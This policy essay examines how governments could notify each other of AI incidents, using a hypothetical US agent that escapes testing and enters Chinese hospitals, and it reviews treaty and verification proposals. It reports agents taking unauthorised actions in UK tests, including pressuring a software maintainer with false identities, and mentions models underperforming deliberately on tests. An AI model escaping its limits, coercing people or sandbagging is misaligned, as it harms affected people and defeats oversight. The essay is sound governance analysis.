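Some American officials will object that any alert helps China judge how far ahead American developers are. Bessent argues that American developers need to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the lead makes talks easier, because Trump's confidence in it gives him more room to approve them. Both could be right, depending on what a message contains. Test results reveal a good deal about the lead, but an alert about an intrusion can omit them. The victim will also have logs of the intrusion whether or not an alert arrives, so withholding the alert conceals less than it seems to.

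A more difficult objection is that a government could use the channel to lie. It might describe a spying operation as a runaway agent. Suppose Chinese analysts discover an American agent in a hospital network and think there is a 30% chance that the US government sent it. They expect Washington to send an alert after 90% of real accidents. After a deliberate operation, they think it would send a detailed alert as cover only 20% of the time, because the details would let China shut the agent out. A vague assurance costs nothing, so they put that at 60%. Their estimate should then change as follows:

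| Message | Chance that the intrusion is deliberate |
|---|---|
| Before any message | 30% |
| Alert with details that let China remove the agent | 9% |
| Vague assurance | 22% |
| No detailed alert, though 90% of accidents lead to one | 77% |
| No detailed alert, and only 40% of accidents lead to one | 36% |

The percentages are invented, but the arithmetic implies that useful details make an alert believable, because a spy would not want to give them away. It also implies that silence becomes suspicious once a channel exists. This is dangerous if the US government is silent only because an American developer hasn't told it anything. Chinese analysts would take that silence as a sign of guilt unless they knew how little American law requires of developers.

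China might also suspend the channel in a dispute. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, which made the defence telephone link practically unusable, according to Karson and Koh. An article on the website China-US Focus describes Chinese suspicion of American motives as reasonable while the United States continues to restrict China's AI development, and calls for a long-term mechanism that worsening relations would not easily interrupt.

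A separate legal text, civilian hosts, a fixed renewal date and reliance on written messages would all help. The presidents' hotline needed someone willing to take a call, and taking a call is a political gesture. A written alert listing the addresses to block is useful even if the recipient is refusing to speak to the sender, and ignoring it would harm the recipient's own hospitals.

Beijing might also demand that American developers first face disclosure and audit rules, arguing that it can't rely on a government whose companies don't have to tell it about most dangerous events. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. But in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so a demand for new American laws would probably end the negotiation.

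The channel can start without them. A narrower condition would be a promise from each government to make its own developers report the few events on the trigger list. Each could do so in its own way, and the duty would apply equally to Chinese companies, whose government's current rules also miss dangerous results in unreleased models. Karson and Koh worry that China will ask for unrelated concessions in return for participating, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both sides to feel similarly threatened, and they see some signs of this, such as Xi's repeated calls for early warning and emergency response.

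Chinese opinion is mixed, and some of it favours cooperation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao finds it remarkable that more than two years had passed since the last official talks, even as incidents with advanced AI increased. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supports the dialogue but calls it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation while limiting exports of advanced technology. The United States tightened those limits again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams now had to put the leaders' understandings into practice.

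### An American agent in Chinese hospitals

Suppose the channel is working in March 2027, with the State Department and CAISI at one end and China's foreign ministry and CAC at the other. At 6.30 p.m. Washington time on Saturday 6 March, staff at an American developer discover that an agent has left its test environment, exploited a flaw in appointment software and entered the systems of at least three Chinese hospitals. Staff can cut the agent off at once because the model runs on the developer's own servers. But it has left small programs on the hospitals' machines, and these may still be running.

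The developer calls CAISI at 7.10, though no American law clearly requires it to, since nobody is known to have been hurt. Officials then have to decide how sure they need to be before alerting Beijing. In the earlier calculation, a false alarm to a rival counted as 300 points of harm. If a late warning would do 2,700 points of harm, because patients might die or Beijing might suspect an attack, the United States should send an alert once the report is more than 10% likely to be true. Based on the developer's logs, the probability is far higher than that. The alert goes out at 8 p.m., which is 9 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing.

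| Field | First alert |
|---|---|
| **Type** | Real event, not an exercise |
| **Time sent** | 7 March, 01:00 UTC |
| **Event** | An AI agent built by a US company has left its authorised limits and entered hospital systems in China |
| **First seen** | 6 March, 23:30 UTC |
| **Intent** | The developer reports that nobody instructed the agent to do this |
| **Systems affected** | Appointment software at three named hospitals; there may be others |
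| **Harm** | None known; harm to patients not ruled out |
| **Containment** | Model cut off; programs left on hospital machines may still be running |
| **Confidence** | 95% that the agent entered the hospitals; cause unknown |
| **Useful now** | Block the 14 attached addresses, cancel the listed logins and keep all logs; do not switch off medical equipment because of this message alone |
| **Contact** | Duty officer's name and number; next update at 02:00 UTC |
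| **Legal status** | Admits no responsibility |

The entry on intent is deliberately weak. A duty officer at the State Department cannot know on a Saturday evening what every intelligence agency is doing, and an assurance that turned out to be false would ruin the channel. The alert therefore gives only the developer's account. The government can give its own assurance only after someone senior enough has asked the agencies.

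A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt at 9.12 and calls back to check that the alert is genuine. The two sides then exchange the following messages.

| Hours after the alert | The US tells China | China tells the US | The US withholds | China withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A fourth hospital, and two more addresses to block | The hospitals have the addresses. Can the agent reach equipment that treats patients? | The names of the developer and model | Whether it had already noticed the intrusion |
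| **6** | No sign that the agent reached such equipment; how to recognise the leftover programs; a senior official's assurance that no US agency was involved | Two hospitals have found the programs, and one has postponed routine operations | How the agent escaped | Maps of the hospitals' networks |
| **24** | The developer's name; a rented server in Singapore that the agent used is now offline | Times and addresses from the hospitals' logs; no patients hurt | The model's test results | Full logs and patients' records |
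| **72** | No activity for 48 hours; a patch for the appointment software is ready | All known programs removed; a request for a written account of the cause | The model's design and training, and a reusable way of escaping | Copies of the programs and its own analysis of them |

At hour 1, China's question about medical equipment matters more than anything about the model. If the American side doesn't know the answer, it should say so, because a hopeful guess could lead a hospital to keep using a machine it should disconnect.

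China will probably learn something about American AI whatever the United States withholds, because its analysts have the programs that the agent wrote and can estimate from them how skilled the model is. The United States can ask China to delete the programs but can't check that it has. If the agent had copied the model itself onto a Chinese server, the United States would badly want China to destroy the copy, and China would have an obvious reason to keep it. An alert would still be the right choice, since the hospitals would otherwise be in danger, but some American officials would argue against sending one.

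The United States names the developer at hour 24 because journalists would probably have found the name by then, and because Chinese technicians can then compare logs directly with the people who understand the agent. CAISI should join those calls, since the company might otherwise disclose more than the government intended or less than the hospitals need.

The written account would go to the standing dialogue, which could review the incident within 30 days under the last of Godek and Elmgren's four functions. One item for that review is the server in Singapore. Because the channel has only two members, American officials had to find the right person there by other means, and hospitals in other countries that used the same appointment software received no alert.

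## Notifying many states and handling concealed violations

A channel between two governments leaves every other country uninformed, and it carries only what the sender is willing to admit.

### Who should tell an affected country

When an AI agent breaks into a system abroad, its developer usually knows the most about it, so the developer should notify the victim directly. But a company's message can go astray, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did, and an email from an unfamiliar company saying its AI has entered the victim's computers looks a lot like a scam. A company also can't say whether its own government was behind the break-in.

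The developer's home government can help with both problems, because its embassy staff know whom to call and its officials can ask the intelligence agencies. But the developer may not have told its government, and the government may have its own reasons to delay, such as protecting an important company or keeping a useful software flaw to itself.

It would be better for the developer and its home government to each send a notice without waiting for the other. The developer could send the technical details to the victim and to the computer emergency response team in the victim's country, which handles serious hacking. Within a day, the home government could confirm that the developer's message was genuine and give its own account of who was responsible. If sanctions prevent the developer from contacting a foreign government, its home government would have to send everything.

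The duty to notify should fall on whoever was running the model, since they have the logs. Sometimes that organisation is neither the model's developer nor a company. In July 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with internet access and some safeguards switched off. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took unauthorised action against real projects and people in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm and reported the episode on 4 August.

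Companies have begun drafting a rule of this kind for themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a plan by more than 120 technology organisations to report incidents and near misses confidentially and give timely notice to any organisation affected. The plan was still a draft in August. Because it covers notice to organisations, a government whose hospitals were at risk might hear only from the hospitals.

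### Reaching everyone else

Connecting every pair of the UN's 193 members directly would require 18,528 channels (193 × 192 ÷ 2), while a central office would need only 193. As a middle option, a notifying government could use existing groups.

| Route | Speed | Technical skill | Trust | Countries that build no frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct notice | Hours, if the contact works | High at the sender, uneven at the recipient | Depends on relations between the two countries | Reaches those the sender knows are affected |
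| Network of AI institutes | Potentially hours, but no public alert procedure exists | High | Fairly high among members | Reaches a minority |
| EU | 2 to 15 days for the developer's report, then however long officials take | High | Backed by law, though companies may fear penalties | Reaches EU members |
| UN or a new body | Years to set up, potentially hours afterwards | Little of its own at first | Broad legitimacy, but governments may withhold secrets | Could reach all of them |

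The network of AI institutes has the best technical staff for the job. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Counting every EU country, the network covers 35 states and leaves out 158 UN members, including China, India and Brazil.

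In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Its members work to agree on how to test models. Shared methods would help them interpret each other's alerts, but sending alerts isn't part of the network's stated job. The United States and Australia both belong, so an alert procedure could have given the Australian government a second way to learn of the Medicare breach, though OpenAI would still have had to tell the American institute first.

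One advantage of the EU route is that developers must use it to report serious incidents. A single report to the AI Office could also warn 27 countries, if the Office passes it on. But the Office has no obvious duty to warn governments outside the EU.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents that can help states decide what to include in a notice. It sets out a standard list of information to report, which countries can adapt to their own rules, but it doesn't oblige anyone to send a notice. If Japan and Brazil both record the system involved and the severity of the harm in the same way, each can understand the other's reports.

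It also fits incidents better than threshold crossings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the OECD and the EU define an incident by harm that has already happened, while some other definitions include potential harm. A capability found in a sealed test would at most count as a hazard, which the OECD treats separately. Marko Grobelnik, an AI expert who works with the OECD's categories, said in Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026) that existing monitoring gives no information about why an incident occurred, which another country needs to know to prevent a similar one.

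The UN has the widest membership but the least ability to handle an alert. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its two new institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members and publishes an annual report on the evidence, but its co-chairs decline to recommend policies because they think this would politicise the panel. The Global Dialogue brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, after which its mandate ends.

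Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can send urgent warnings outside working hours. The panel could still describe which kinds of crossing should concern countries without developers, and the Dialogue could use its May session to ask every government to name a contact point. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, one participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies. For alerts, that might mean keeping the list of contacts and leaving the technical work to the institutes.

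More than 400 scientists called for a stronger system in an October 2026 letter, described in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. They want an international body to receive a report of every security incident in which an AI system escapes containment, and eventually to make the reports public. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would also receive incident reports. The letter's proposal would cover the break-ins of 2026, but not a model that showed a dangerous ability without escaping containment.

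A new body would also need both leading AI powers as members. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, including few African countries and no Western ones. If Western governments set up a rival body, each would receive reports mainly from its own side's developers, and a country that joined only one would miss many of the warnings sent to the other.

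### What surveys of national rules find

A warning is of little use to a country where nobody is responsible for receiving it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including the EU, Australia, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched laws, guidance and strategies up to 30 July 2026, using AI models to help extract the text. They recorded a rule as missing only after completing a predefined search.

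A review of twenty jurisdictions found 382 relevant provisions, of which 22% were in binding law and only 27 dealt with reporting serious incidents. Half of the jurisdictions had no reporting rule of their own. France and Germany had only the EU's, and Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had none at all. Outside the EU, no law in force required the developer of a general-purpose model to report a serious incident.

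Even where rules exist, most are incomplete. Nineteen of the 27 give no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Many countries route AI reports through older systems for bank failures or hacking, which may not respond to an AI incident that involves neither. Schwab and colleagues also found no office in the sample whose job is to combine reports about different developers' models. If the same fault harmed people in Lagos through one company's model and in Lima through another's, nobody would be responsible for connecting the two cases.

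The study measures written rules rather than practice and leaves out defence. It also covers reports to a country's own authorities, so it can't show how many governments would warn a neighbouring country.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closer to that question. The conference is a Beijing-based international organisation, and researchers from Renmin University and the University of Cambridge led the project. They graded public evidence on 24 countries, including the United States and China, against 22 indicators, with a cut-off date of 31 August 2026. Fourteen countries had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international AI governance, but only seven had them for cross-border notification and joint exercises, and six for reporting incidents and near misses.

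The researchers' count of seven countries that could send an urgent alert is probably too high. A country qualifies if it has taken part in a multinational exercise involving AI and has either an information-sharing agreement or a jointly published notice or guidance document. A government could meet that standard without ever having warned anyone of an AI incident. But the researchers counted only public evidence, so they would have missed any confidential channel. The World Internet Conference recommends that each country have specialist contact points, with agreed response deadlines.

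### When a government denies a crossing

Suppose engineers in Chile find an unknown AI agent in the software that runs the national power grid. Its traffic leads to a data centre in a country with several large AI developers, and that country's government says it knows of no incident. The government may be lying, or it may not know, either because the developer hasn't told anyone or because a criminal rented the server.

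Chile at least has its own logs as evidence, which it would not have if the dispute were about a result in a sealed test.

Chile should start with a request that an honest government can easily answer. It could give the times and internet addresses from its logs, ask who was using those machines, and ask the other government to make the company keep its records. Asking privately lets officials who didn't know about the break-in find out and correct themselves, which would be much harder after a public accusation.

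Some disputes will be about how red lines are worded. Schwab and colleagues found limits on loss of control in four jurisdictions, each with a different threshold. The United Arab Emirates forbids systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, the Australian state of New South Wales requires limits on self-copying, India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU's Code sets out when developers should not proceed. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether it had crossed a red line.

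A government that wants to clear itself has a few ways to do so without handing over secrets:

- **Sealed logs.** Each day, the developer calculates a short code from its logs and leaves the code with a neutral party. If Chile later asks about one particular hour, the developer reveals the log for that hour, and the neutral party checks it against the code. Any later change to the log would make the check fail.
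- **A supervised test.** A team that both sides accept tests the model in the developer's building and reports only whether it passed an agreed threshold. A similar code, calculated from the weights, shows that the developer hasn't substituted a weaker model.
- **Computing records.** Researchers are developing chips and cryptographic methods that could prove how much computing went into a model without exposing the model itself.

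None of these methods is conclusive. The codes prove that nobody altered a log afterwards, but the log may have been false or incomplete from the start. A supervised test does not cover a second model in another building, and the tested model may underperform deliberately. The methods for checking computing are still immature. All three work better when a government is trying to prove its innocence than when it is determined to hide something.

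### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most demanding plan for dealing with concealment comes from advocates of halting advanced AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They believe that AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

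One proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's notification threshold. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the treaty through a technical body and an Executive Council. The council would start with two members, and other countries might join later.

| Stage | Provision | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Governments report any training run above 10²² operations before it starts | Computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do |
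| Intelligence | Each country uses satellites and other remote methods, and may not conceal activities from them | Small projects leave little to see |
| Informants | Staff can report anonymously, secrecy agreements don't bind them, and governments offer them and their families asylum | A rival could use asylum to recruit researchers |
| Interviews | The US and China question researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations | The researcher's own government may oversee the interview |
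| Clarification | A government acknowledges a concern within 36 hours and explains within 5 days | The explanation may be false |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors get access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any country | The US and China must both agree |
| Response | More monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Fear of punishment may discourage honest reports |

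The treaty sets limits on computing, so it largely avoids having to detect a crossing in a sealed test, because a data centre is much harder to hide than a test result. It would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need four years to reach the banned level.

That margin would shrink if training methods kept improving. After two years of the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the same 16 chips could do in about five months what takes four years today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which is far harder to police. The drafters concede that such a project might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

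A more basic fault in the inspection rule is that the Executive Council decides by consensus. If the United States suspected a violation at a Chinese data centre, China could veto the inspection, and the United States could do the same for a site in Texas. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

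A country with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may take military action alone, without the Council's prior approval, if the action is necessary and proportionate. The Council reviews it afterwards. A veto could therefore leave the suspicious country to choose between doing nothing and using force. The drafters might reply that this danger would discourage vetoes, and that a country with nothing to hide would let the inspectors in.

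Twenty-four hours is also long enough to destroy digital evidence. Officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which would stop staff from removing racks of chips but not from deleting test logs or sending a model's weights elsewhere over the internet. An informant would probably be more useful than an inspection for finding a concealed capability. Tips would help inspectors find hidden chips too. If a country had 200 possible sites and inspectors chose 20 at random, they would have a 10% chance of visiting the one hiding the chips. A tip that narrowed the list to 40 would raise that chance to 50%.

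### The case for voluntary exchange

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Under it, the United States would lose its technological lead and could expose secrets to inspectors. The best argument for a voluntary exchange is that it requires much less of governments. They could start with contact points and a common form, as in the proposals for a US-China channel, and share near misses that would cause little embarrassment. Eurasia Review suggests that each record describe the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects.

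Such an exchange needs enough members to make contributing worthwhile, and some confidence that recipients won't use a report to punish the sender. The UK institute promptly reported its own agents' misbehaviour, which suggests that at least one government body will disclose an awkward episode. But nobody was harmed, and the institute's reputation depends on finding problems. A government whose military had built a dangerous model would have very different incentives.

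| Event | Voluntary exchange | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An agent accidentally enters foreign hospitals | Works fairly well, because both sides want it out | Five days is too long to wait for an explanation |
| A developer finds a dangerous ability in a permitted model | Works if the developer tells its government and the government chooses to share | Limits on computing may not catch it |
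| A state secretly trains a huge model on 10,000 chips | Fails, because the state won't volunteer it | Chip records, power use or an informant would probably reveal it |
| A few researchers secretly find a much cheaper way to train models | Fails | Forbidden, but hard to detect |

The two approaches could be adopted in sequence. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, which a country could accept without wanting a halt. The clarification procedure would be the easiest part to borrow, since a promise to acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days requires no inspectors and no limits on training. Chile would at least know by when to expect an answer. If the answer never came or was false, Chile would have only its own logs under a voluntary scheme, and whatever pressure it could persuade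 other countries to apply.
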